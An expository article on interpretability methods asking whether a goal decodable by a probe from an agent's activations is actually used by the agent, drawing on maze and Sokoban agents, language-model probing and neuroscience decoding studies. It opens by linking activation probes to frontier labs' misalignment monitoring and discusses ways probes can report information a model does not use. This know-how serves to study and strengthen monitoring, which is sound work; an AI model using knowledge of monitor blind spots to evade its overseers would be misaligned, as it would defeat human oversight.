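# When a Goal Can Be Decoded from an Agent's Activity, Does the Agent Use It?

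## What a goal probe measures and what it means for an agent to use the goal

A probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict some variable from the internal activity of a brain or an artificial neural network. A goal probe predicts where an agent is heading. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the method to neuroscience, where researchers began training such models on brain recordings in the early 2000s, and date its arrival in machine learning to about 2016. A successful goal probe establishes that the activity contains information about the goal, but not that this information helps produce the agent's actions. The distinction matters in practice because developers now use internal activity to monitor models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal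 monitoring system. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the worry that models' written reasoning will become a poorer guide as a reason for Anthropic to deploy more tools that inspect activations directly.

### The agent and the probe

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent simple enough to serve as a running example. The agent is a network of 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes toward a piece of cheese. It receives a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. In between, every layer computes a set of numbers, called its activations. About halfway through the network there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids ("channels") of 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11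 channels whose high values move with the cheese.

They found the channels by eye, but an investigator can also find goal information by fitting a probe. The investigator runs the network on several thousand mazes, records the activity r in each, and labels each record with the true coordinates of the cheese, g. A linear probe estimates each coordinate as a weighted sum of the activities plus a constant, ĝ = v·r + b, and training adjusts v and b until the estimates are close to the labels. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between the activity and the estimate, so it can recover codes that no weighted sum can. For example, if two units are both high or both low when the goal is on the left, and differ when it is on the right, a linear probe does no better than guessing, while a small multilayer perceptron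 learns the rule easily. Investigators often train both kinds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained both on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to recover a map of the grid world the model was navigating, and then examined whether the model's moves made sense given that map.

The score has to come from mazes that the probe did not train on. A linear probe on all 32,768 activations has 32,769 parameters for each coordinate, so with 5,000 training mazes it can in general fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The score also needs a baseline. In the maze agent's training data, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region of squares in the top-right corner. If every square there is equally likely, always guessing the middle one gives an average error of only 1.2 squares along each axis, without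 any access to the network.

When a probe outputs probabilities over locations instead of coordinates, its expected loss gives a lower bound on how many bits of information the activity carries about the goal. Harding (2023) sets out the argument in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The information that the activity carries about the goal is I(g; r) = H(g) − H(g | r), the uncertainty about the goal before observing the activity minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss L, the standard penalty for giving low probability to the right answer, is never below H(g | r), so I(g; r) is at least H(g) − L. For example, if the goal is equally likely to be in any of 16 regions, H(g) is 4 bits, and a probe with an expected loss of 1 bit shows that the activity carries at least 3 bits about the goal.

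A probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on how much information about the goal is in the agent's activity, but no upper bound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, accordingly notes that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it.

The later arguments treat one coordinate of the goal at a time. Let f(g) be the average activity of the units when the goal is at g, and let f', the signal direction, be the change in that average when the goal moves by one square. Activity also varies while the goal stays put, and Σ is the covariance of that nuisance variation. Σ is not zero even in an artificial network with no random noise, because mazes with the cheese in the same place differ in their walls and in where the agent stands. Later layers turn the activity r into an action a. In the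 simplest model, they compute a decision variable d = w·r, whose sign determines, for example, whether the agent goes left or right. Nothing in the probe's training forces its weights v to match the agent's read-out weights w, which the investigator has to estimate.

### From decodable to used

People who report a successful goal probe may have any of three claims in mind, and each asks for more than the one above it:

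- The goal is decodable: some probe recovers g from r.
- The activity that carries the goal affects the agent's actions.
- That activity affects actions as a goal would, so that writing a different location into it sends the agent to that location.

In a toy network with two units, a probe can decode the goal from a unit that does not affect the agent's behavior. The average activity of unit 1 is 2g and that of unit 2 is g, so f' = (2, 1). The agent steers by unit 2 alone, so w = (0, 1). A probe that halves the activity of unit 1 recovers the goal. Adding 6 to unit 1 moves the probe's estimate three squares to the right, but the agent walks exactly as before because d has not changed. When the goal itself moves three squares to the right, unit 2 and d both rise by 3, and the agent may well turn the other way.

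Information can affect an agent's actions without affecting them the way a goal would, and this difference is easy to overlook. Almost any large enough edit to a network changes what it does. For example, an edit may make an agent walk into a wall without changing its destination. Other cases are subtler because the same units often carry several kinds of information. If the channels that track the cheese also carry information about nearby walls, an edit to them may change the agent's route by altering the wall information.

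To get around this difficulty, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activity in the 11 cheese-following channels with activity from a different maze. They measured the effect at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The swap changed the most probable move in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The second figure should have been zero if the channels acted only through the cheese's location. The channels therefore act mostly, but not entirely, through that location.

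Strictly, an agent uses an encoded goal when changing only that encoding changes the agent's actions as a real change of goal would, on inputs that the agent normally meets. The word "only" excludes edits that work by disturbing the encoding of something else. Where two cheese locations call for the same next step, a real change of goal leaves the step unchanged, and so should a correct edit. The 40% in the maze experiment should therefore be compared with the rate at which moving the actual cheese changes the step, rather than with 100%. The condition about normal inputs excludes effects that appear only once the investigator has pushed the activity far outside its usual range.

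Work on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, already nearly meets this standard. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) states that a probe's success does not show that the agent uses what the probe decodes, and measures how often editing the activations changes the agent's action to match the edit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an edit as a success only if the agent then solves the level by the inferior route that the edit specifies.

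An agent can use a goal in this sense to a greater or lesser degree. In some mazes the maze agent walks to the top-right corner, where the cheese lay during training, instead of to the cheese. Mini and colleagues tried to predict the agent's choice in about 5,000 mazes where it had to pick one or the other. They used three distances: the distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese. The cheese's location is thus one of at least two influences on the agent's choice, and its weight depends on the maze. The 11 channels also do not account for all of the cheese's influence. Writing a false location into them redirected the agent only partially, and less well than moving the actual cheese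 did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

Whether a network uses the information a probe recovers can also depend on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe recovered the count very well from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one where the replacement had no effect. Anyone who claims that an agent uses a goal should specify the layer and the range of inputs, and estimate how much of the effect of a real goal change can be reproduced by editing the activations.

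### The case for decoding, and where it stops

Neuroscientists debated this question about brain imaging before anyone raised it about artificial agents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) hold that a common inference in the neuroscience literature, which they call "the decoder's dictum", is false. The dictum is that if information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays its role in the system because of that information.

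There is a serious argument for this view, which Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct before attacking it. The eye already contains all the visual information that the brain can act on, but in a form that no neuron could use directly to guide a movement. The later stages of vision reformat it. To a first approximation, a downstream neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. So when a linear classifier succeeds, it has found information that a single downstream neuron could pick up in one step. A powerful nonlinear classifier might have done the reformatting itself, but a linear one is too weak for that, so the brain must have done it. The argument looks even stronger for artificial networks, because a standard unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum.

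This shows only that the rest of the agent could pick up the goal, not that it does. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because training drives them to use whatever separates the conditions, whether or not the brain relies on it. In the toy network above, if both units have the same amount of independent noise, a probe that minimizes squared error puts twice as much weight on unit 1 as on unit 2 because unit 1 responds twice as strongly to the goal, even though the agent does not read unit 1 at all.

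Their clearest evidence comes from visual motion. Area V5/MT+ of the human brain specializes in motion, and most of its cells encode direction, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex (V1). Yet an imaging experiment by Seymour and colleagues (2009) classified motion correctly 86% of the time from V1 and only 65% of the time from V5/MT+. Ranking the areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is more specialized for motion than V5/MT+. V1's higher accuracy probably comes from a bias in how V1 and its neighbors respond to different directions, which the scanner picks up but which has little to do with how those areas encode motion. Classifiers can also miss information that an area represents. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that certain areas strongly represent the identity of faces, but classifiers failed to recover it from scanner images of the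 same areas.

Ritchie and colleagues also doubt the popular fix of showing that decoding predicts behavior. In one experiment, an object's category could be decoded from two areas of the visual system, but only decoding from the lateral occipital complex depended on whether the person answered correctly. This is weak evidence that the person's answer drew on that area, because information in an area can correlate with what the brain uses without being used itself. They would prefer a model of how the observer turns the activity into a response, with predictions that go beyond right and wrong. For example, signal detection theory predicts that people respond faster when the activity lies farther from the boundary between two categories, and measurements with two kinds of brain recording confirmed this.

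Only some of these problems with decoding brain images apply to a maze agent. Each element of a brain image averages blood flow over a great many neurons, and neurons don't take blood flow as input. A probe on an artificial network avoids this source of error because it works on the same numbers that the next layer receives. But it can still exploit any information that helps it decode the goal, whether or not the agent uses that information.

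A linear probe is also less like a downstream unit than it sounds. In a convolutional network like the maze agent, each unit in the next layer receives input from only a small patch of the grid, while a probe on the whole grid can combine activity from opposite corners. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps from one layer to the next in language models are nonlinear, as are many computations within the branches of a single neuron, so a linear probe may miss information that the system can use.

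Ivanova and colleagues wrote for machine-learning researchers who were repeating debates that neuroscientists had already had. They distinguish five aims an investigator may have in using a probe: to find out whether a feature is predictable at all, to compare rival descriptions of the activity, to guide interventions, to find out whether later stages could easily extract the feature, and to discover structure in how the network represents the feature. The right flexibility and direction for a probe depend on the aim. Most probes are decoders, which predict the goal from the activity. An encoder predicts the activity from the goal and shows how much of each unit's variation the goal explains. In the notation above, fitting an encoder estimates f, and the variation it leaves unexplained gives Σ. An encoder can show that the goal accounts for only a tiny share of a layer's activity, with walls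 accounting for the rest, even when a decoder recovers the goal perfectly from that layer.

A probe's flexibility matters because of a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". If each layer computes its activity from the previous layer alone, no layer can contain more information about the goal than the one before it. A flexible enough probe can therefore decode from any earlier layer, including the input, whatever a probe can decode from a later one. In the same way, a flexible enough probe could decode a face's identity from activity in the retina, even though the retina does not recognize faces.

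The maze agent is an extreme case because its input is an image that shows the cheese, so the goal can be decoded from the pixels before the network processes them. Even a linear probe's success in a middle layer is less impressive than it looks. A convolutional layer applies the same small detectors at every point of the image. If one of them responds to the color of cheese, it produces a map with a bright spot where the cheese is, and a weighted sum over that map gives the cheese's coordinates, whether or not anything later in the network depends on them. Decoding the goal is more informative when the goal is absent from the current input and the agent has to remember it or work it out, because the network must at least have done some processing to retain or infer it.

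Ivanova and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had systematically shown that simple probes tend to find the features that matter for behavior, and later results are not encouraging. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activity as a combination of a few components from a large set. It then ranked the features by how closely they align with a linear probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than deleting the same number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe. Probes can therefore find features that drive behavior, but they also find others, and researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds from the probe's weights.

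### What an account of representation adds

Harding turned philosophers' notion of representation into experiments on language models. Under this account, a component of a model represents a property if its activity carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. The use criterion is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information. Harding proposes using probes as substitutes for those layers. The investigator trains several successful probes of a kind that the later layers could plausibly resemble, then looks for an edit that makes every one of them less certain about the property but leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the model does its task worse after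 the edit, it was using the information.

The requirement about other properties helps rule out competing explanations for a change in behavior. Harding imagines the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An investigator erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. The model may have been using that information, but the edit may also have damaged its encoding of the sentence's grammatical structure, which could explain the same result. For a maze agent, the edit would need to preserve information about the walls and the agent's own position.

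Harding's criterion of use is weaker than the strict sense given earlier. It requires only that performance suffer when the information is removed, and an agent may walk worse without the information for reasons that have little to do with having a destination. Harding's framework also contains the stronger test, which is an edit that moves all the stand-in probes toward a chosen value and leaves everything else unchanged. If the agent uses the goal, this edit should make it head for the chosen place.

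Checking for misrepresentation helps distinguish failures that look the same from the outside. Suppose the agent walks to the corner while the cheese lies elsewhere. If the activity encodes the corner as the cheese's location, and correcting the encoding sends the agent to the cheese, then the agent had the location wrong. If the activity encodes the cheese's true location all along, the agent went to the corner for some other reason.

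*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of this account. It argues that tying the criteria to a particular task makes claims about representation less general, and it drops misrepresentation from the list because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Neither objection matters much for studying goal probes, because the task there is always to reach a place, and the test for a misplaced goal is informative whether or not misrepresentation belongs in a definition of representation.

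Harding concedes that no experiment will meet the criteria exactly. Nobody can train every plausible probe or leave every other property unchanged, and backup mechanisms in later layers may hide the effect of editing an early layer. Harding therefore also treats representation as a matter of degree, and the threshold for saying that a component represents a property depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

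After a goal probe succeeds, an investigator can run the remaining tests roughly from least to most demanding. The first three need only observation. The investigator rules out other reasons for the probe's success, checks whether the agent's choices vary with the decoded goal while the true goal stays fixed (neuroscientists measure this as choice probability), and compares the probe's weights with the agent's read-out weights. This comparison becomes difficult when many units carry the same goal information. The last two tests are interventions. The investigator first removes the goal information, then uses steering or activation patching to change the location it encodes. Of these tests, only the last directly addresses whether the agent uses the goal in the strict sense.

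## Ruling out other reasons the goal can be decoded

A goal probe can score well on an agent that ignores its goal. The input may show the goal, and the network may pass that information along. The probe may memorize or compute the answer itself. The goal may usually be near something else that the network encodes, such as a corner. Or the network may keep track of the goal for another output, such as an estimate of future reward. Researchers can check for all of these with better baselines and test mazes, mostly without changing the agent.

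### Baselines for what the input already shows

The simplest baseline is a probe of the same kind, trained on the same labels, but given the raw observation instead of the activations. If it scores about as well, the network may only be passing along goal information that was already in the observation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that probes on a Sokoban agent's activations predicted its future moves far better than probes on the raw board.

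*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that probes can recover facts about a word's characters from the model's activity at that word, but largely because the token embedding already contains them. The embedding is the fixed vector that the model looks up for each piece of text before any processing. A further signal appears late in the network, at the position where the model answers, but only when the prompt asks about the characters. Baselines restricted to the word itself, along with other controls, eliminated several claims that would have followed from a simpler analysis.

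Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide what a network adds. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any cell of a 4-by-4 grid, so there are 4 bits of uncertainty. If a probe on the pixels (the baseline) recovers only the row and a probe on the activations recovers only the column, each leaves 2 bits, and the difference is zero. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by training one probe on the baseline and the activations together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. In the example, the first probe leaves no uncertainty and the second leaves 2 bits, so the activations add 2 bits.

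Investigators can also train a probe on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights, since random layers preserve a lot of information about their input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave an untrained image network pictures of large letters built from small copies of another letter. Linear decoders on its last convolutional layer identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training the network to name one of the letters made that letter easier to decode and the other harder, though still above chance. So if a goal probe does no better on the trained network than on the untrained one, the comparison gives no evidence that training made the goal more accessible. If the probe does worse, training has probably partly suppressed the goal.

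### Probes that memorize or compute the answer

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on find these categories in a language model's activations or just learn the labels word by word. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

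On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% but its real accuracy only to 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. A linear probe was about as accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. This suggests that it relied less on recognizing individual words when reading the trained layer.

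A maze probe can memorize in a similar way. Suppose an investigator records 50 steps in each of 100 mazes and splits the 5,000 records at random into a training half and a test half. Practically every maze will have records in both halves, so the probe can predict the goal in the test half by memorizing which goal location goes with which walls. To check for this, the investigator can relabel all of each maze's records with one random goal location and retrain the probe. If the probe predicts the random locations in the test half, it can memorize mazes, and the investigator should split the records by maze instead.

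Low selectivity does not show that the network fails to encode the goal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task relatively trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes ran on a random network, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Suppose one of the maze agent's channels is bright at the cheese's square and dark everywhere else. A linear probe has a separate weight for each square, so it can learn any assignment of labels to goal squares, true or scrambled. The probe's selectivity is therefore zero, even though the channel encodes the goal perfectly.

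Testing a probe on random labels also cannot reveal whether it computes the goal itself, because random labels follow no rule that a probe could compute. For example, suppose the goal lies where the row of a red marker meets the column of a blue one. If the network encodes the positions of both markers, even a linear probe can output the goal's coordinates, whether or not the network combined them. The investigator can test for this by showing the same markers in episodes where an instruction puts the goal somewhere else. If the probe still outputs the crossing point, it is computing that point from the markers.

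Limiting a probe's capacity helps against both problems. A probe that looks for the cheese at one position of the maze network's grids at a time, using the same weights everywhere, needs only 129 parameters instead of tens of thousands and cannot store a list of mazes. The Sokoban probes were of the same kind, with 160 parameters. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* varied the probe's size as another check, on the reasoning that larger probes should consistently perform better if the probe is doing the navigating. They did not, though a larger probe can also perform worse because it overfits.

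### Mazes that separate the goal from the corner and the next step

Suppose an investigator trains a probe on mazes that, like the maze agent's training mazes, always have the goal in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. The mazes share a bottom-left corner and are 9, 13, 17, 21 or 25 squares wide, equally often. The goal's column is the width minus a random whole number from 0 to 4. A probe that detects only the right-hand wall can estimate the column as the width minus 2, with an average error of 1.2 squares. The variance of the goal's column is 34, of which 32 comes from the width and 2 from the goal's place within the region. The probe therefore explains 94% of the variance with no information about the goal beyond "top right".

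The rule also holds in new mazes of the same kind, so the investigator needs mazes where the goal can be anywhere to reveal the probe's error. If those mazes are 25 squares wide and the goal is equally likely to be in any column, the probe still predicts column 23 and misses by 10.2 squares on average. Always predicting the middle column would miss by only 6.2. This failure shows that the probe learned a shortcut, but the network may still encode the goal. The investigator can check by training a new probe on mazes with goals everywhere.

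Even when goals are scattered, the agent's next step is correlated with the goal's location, because agents tend to step toward their goals. If an agent steps toward the goal's side in 80% of the mazes where it moves sideways, a probe that decodes only the next step can classify the goal as left or right with 80% accuracy. Including enough detours that the goal is on the left and right equally often after either step reduces that accuracy to 50%. Investigators should sort the mazes by the step the agent actually takes rather than the correct step, since a confused agent's activity may encode the step it takes.

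One test set can vary the goal area, the first step and the maze size together. Four goal areas that fit inside the smallest maze, four first steps and three maze sizes give 48 combinations, so 20 mazes of each make 960. A probe that relies only on the step and the corner scores 25% on the goal area. Pairs of mazes with identical walls but different goals test whether the probe relies on the wall layout. A probe that uses only the walls gives the same estimate for both mazes in a pair, so it picks the right one of the two goals half the time.

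When investigators cannot design the inputs so freely, they can shuffle the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from the hidden states of two language models. A probe could have done well by inferring a state's position in the text, because success rates differ between positions. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For mazes, the investigator would shuffle goal locations among mazes with the same corner and the same first step. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions, also requires a comparison with the strongest classifier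 that one can build from surface differences. For a goal probe, that classifier would receive the corner, the walls and the next step.

A further test is to train the probe on some goals and test it on the others. Neuroscientists call this general method cross-condition generalization, and *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes how they use it with linear decoders. It can reveal changes in a code that ordinary decoding misses. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned a task whose context was signaled by different colors in two stimulus sets. At first, cells selective for context in one set tended not to be selective for it in the other (a correlation of −0.15). The correlation rose to 0.37 with learning, and by then a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.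 If a goal probe has separate weights for every square, a failure on held-out squares is ambiguous, because its weights for those squares were never trained. The 129-parameter probe does not have this problem.

Transfer tests also point to another confound, the agent's own position. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of the screen scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person chose to pursue. It scored 0.32 on the unchosen prey, which is below chance and means the left-right code was reversed. If an artificial agent also encodes its own position and its target similarly, a goal probe may respond to both. The agent is often near the goal late in an episode, so test mazes should also vary the agent's position relative to the goal.

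### Goal information kept for a value estimate

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The two often share most of their layers. Tracking the goal helps the critic estimate the reward even if the actor doesn't use the goal. For example, an agent that walks to the corner wherever the goal is will still collect the reward when the goal lies on its way. If the reward is 1 and shrinks by 1% with each step of delay, the critic should estimate 0.90 when the agent will reach the goal in 10 steps, 0.74 when it will take 30, and 0 when it will miss the goal. A probe on the shared layers may therefore find a goal that only the critic uses.

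The most direct control is to train the actor and critic as separate networks and probe the actor's for the goal. If the probe does no better than the baselines, the goal information in the shared layers was probably there for the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found that, compared with a shared network, a separate actor carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and a separate critic carried 35% more. But information about value rose in both, by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic. So a separate actor carries a lot of information about value even though it doesn't have to output value. Decoding the goal from a separate actor also doesn't settle why the original shared network encodes it.

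An easier check compares goals that the agent would reach in the same number of steps. The value estimate is the same for all of them, so a probe that reads only this estimate cannot tell them apart. Earlier layers could still encode the goal's location so that the critic can compute the estimate. Conversely, a probe for value can rely on information about the agent's path. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* notes that some of its probes for value probably work by counting the squares that the agent will step on.

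### Networks encode properties that their task does not need

A trained network may also encode a property that it doesn't need for any of its outputs. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with datasets in which one property was useless for the task. Their networks read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judged whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network choose an answer. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178).

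For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the full dataset, in which the property varied. They then froze each network and trained a perceptron with 200 hidden units to recover the property from the network's sentence vectors. The probing data contained both values of the property. The words that signaled the property in the training set did not appear in the test set, so memorizing them would not help.

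The probes did almost equally well whether the property had been useless in training or had varied. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, they recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy in the first case and 82.9% in the second. The figures were 78.8% and 79.5% for the subject's grammatical number, and 75.5% and 76.1% for the object's. Guessing would have scored 50%. Across four networks and three properties, making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

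Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When the same recurrent network started with random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the useless properties could still be decoded from networks that started this way, with accuracies between 61% and 71%, about the same as when the properties had varied. Many current agents start as pretrained language models, so a goal probe on such an agent also needs a baseline from the same probe on the model before it trained as an agent.

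Ravichander and colleagues then built a synthetic task to control exactly how a property relates to the answer. The premise and hypothesis are strings of a's and b's, and the premise implies the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. They inserted a c after the first letter of some strings, and trained a probe to detect whether a string contained one. The four versions of the data, with 20,000 training pairs each, differed in which strings received a c:

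| Condition | Strings that receive a c | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half of premises and hypotheses | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that start with a | 93.6% |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that start with a | 91.1% |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the premise implies the hypothesis | 100.0% |

Always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.2%, and the network solved its own task perfectly in all four conditions. A letter that was pure noise was only about 10 points less decodable than one that revealed the answer. The noise condition is the clearest evidence, because in the uncorrelated condition a "c" marks the premises that start with "a", so the network could have used it in place of the first letter.

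Smaller networks encoded the c less well while solving the task just as well, which suggests that spare capacity matters. The maze agent's middle layer has plenty of spare capacity. Making the probe larger did not consistently raise its accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues also trained the network to hide the c's from an adversarial classifier, but in the noise condition a new probe still detected them at least 94.5% of the time.

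A defender of probing could fairly reply that finding a c in the raw string is trivial. Ravichander and colleagues did not compare their probe with one on the raw strings or one on an untrained network. Those comparisons might have shown that the network was only passing its input along.

Newer results are harder to explain this way. *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (2026) measured how much a network that processes mouse brain recordings retained about which session a recording came from, which the study counts as a nuisance. An untrained version retained 14% of this information and a trained one 42%, so beating the untrained baseline does not show that a network needs what it encodes. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) probed networks for mathematical properties they had not been trained on. The probes explained 21% of the variance when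 the networks had been trained on one other property and 31% when they had been trained on eight. Yet when asked for such properties directly, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes on language models recovered geometric relations better than classifiers given only the input, but the models' answers did not fully express that information.

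This finding needs qualifying, because information that looks useless may have a use elsewhere. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover squares that did not affect the next legal moves. Their accuracy was above chance but lower than for squares that did, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The paper traces the encoding of the irrelevant squares to two sources. Later predictions can use earlier activity, so training favors preparing information in advance. The network also applies the same weights at every move, so a computation that helps at one move runs at the others too. Similarly, an agent in a corridor with only one way forward may encode the goal because it will matter at the next junction. Neither source explains the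 noise condition, where the c's never mattered.

Decoding can also miss features that matter. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that simple linear features are easy to find in a network's activity and do affect its behavior, but that other important features may be hard to detect unless the investigator already knows what to look for.

Investigators who can train a second agent can apply Ravichander and colleagues' design to goals. They would reward the second agent only for reaching the top-right corner and place the cheese at random. If a probe decodes the cheese's location from this agent's activity as accurately as from the original agent's, the probe's success on the original is no evidence that the original uses that location.

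If a goal probe beats the baselines and still works when the goal, corner, walls and first step vary independently, the trained network very likely encodes the goal's location. This does not show that the agent uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the features most closely aligned with a probe for truthfulness overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output.

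## Testing whether the agent's choices vary with the decoded goal

If an agent uses the goal that a probe decodes, the agent's mistakes should tend to match the probe's. Suppose the cheese is on the left in a set of mazes, but in some of them the network's activity looks more like its usual activity for cheese on the right. The agent should go right more often in those mazes than in the others. Researchers can check this without editing the network. Neuroscientists developed the method to test whether neurons that respond to a stimulus also contribute to an animal's judgment of it.

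### Choice probability

In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) recorded 299 neurons in the visual motion area MT of four monkeys. A monkey watched a patch of dots for two seconds, then looked at one of two targets to report which of two opposite directions the dots had moved in. Some of the dots moved together, and the rest appeared at random positions. When few or none moved together, the monkey's choice varied between trials with the same stimulus, and so did the neuron's spike count.

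The researchers took the trials with one stimulus and split the neuron's spike counts into two groups by the monkey's choice. The first group came from trials in which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction, the one that makes it fire most, and the second came from the rest. Choice probability is the chance that a count drawn at random from the first group is higher than one drawn at random from the second. If the counts are 12, 15 and 18 in the first group and 10, 13 and 16 in the second, the first group's count is higher in 6 of the 9 possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67. Choice probability also equals the area under the curve that plots the share of the first group above a threshold against the share of the second group above it, for every possible threshold.

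The mean was near 0.55, and neurons fired about 7% more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. The effect is so small that an estimate for a single neuron is reliable only with roughly 100 trials for each choice. The researchers tested each neuron by shuffling the choices among its trials 2,000 times. Only 25–29% of neurons differed significantly from chance, and most of those were above 0.5.

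Britten and colleagues then tested other explanations. Random dots differ from trial to trial, so some trials might by chance have contained more rightward motion, which would affect both the neuron and the monkey. But the choice probability stayed about the same when they repeated exactly the same dots across trials. It fell to slightly below 0.5 when they moved the dots out of the part of the visual field that the neuron responds to. The relationship appeared when the neuron was informative about the task, as expected if the monkey were using the neuron's activity.

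### Intersection information

Choice probability holds the stimulus fixed, so it does not measure how much of a neuron's information about the stimulus also informs the choice. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) defines intersection information to measure this. Measuring stimulus information and choice information separately is not enough, because the two may be unrelated.

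For example, suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any quarter of a maze. A layer encodes whether the goal is in the upper or lower half, and whether the agent's last sideways step was to the left or the right, which is independent of the goal. At a junction, the agent turns left or right toward the goal's side half the time, and otherwise repeats its last sideways step. It gets the goal's left-right side from elsewhere in the network. The layer carries 1 bit about the goal and 0.19 bits about the choice, and the goal itself carries 0.19 bits about the choice. The intersection information is still zero, because the layer encodes only whether the goal is up or down, which doesn't affect the choice between left and right.

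The definition relies on a way of splitting the information that two variables carry about a third. Some of it is available from either variable (the shared information, SI), some from only one of them, and some only from both together. With goal g, activity r and action a, intersection information is

min{ SI(a : {g; r}), SI(g : {r; a}) }.

The first term is the information about the action that the goal and the activity share, and the second is the information about the goal that the activity and the action share. The first term can be positive even when the activity carries no information about the goal, but the second is then zero, so intersection information is defined as the smaller of the two. It cannot exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables.

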